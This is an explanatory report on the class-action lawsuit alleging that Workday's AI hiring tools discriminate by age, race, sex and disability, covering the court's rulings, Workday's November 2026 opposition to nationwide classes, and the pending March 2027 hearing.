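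At this stage the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations to obtain the order, and the court did not decide whether the tools discriminate. The order's main consequence was that the court would notify other applicants of the case. In the judge's words, "the critical issue" remained whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40.

In January 2026, a week before their motion for a class action was due, the plaintiffs asked for six more months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) wrote that their lawyers' conduct raised serious questions about whether they could adequately represent the group. On June 22, 2026, the judge refused to remove claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, as reported in Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

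The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

- the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, which decide for themselves whether to switch on each feature and whom to reject;
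- two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data;
- for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the two sides exchanged do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

The court has not ruled on any of these arguments. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, a rejection or no reply, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, since most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without each feature, but that requires the applicants' ages. Graduation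 dates might provide estimates, though with some error.

The Justice Department's opinion poses little threat to the age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination from the opinion because constitutional review is less strict for classifications by age than for those by race. The age claim faces a different obstacle, since two federal appeals courts have held that the age statute lets employees but not job applicants sue over disparate impact. Those rulings do not bind a court in California. The opinion is a greater threat to the race and sex claims, if the judge finds its reasoning persuasive.

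The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each member will have to pursue an age claim separately and would need evidence about software and hiring records that only Workday and its customers hold.
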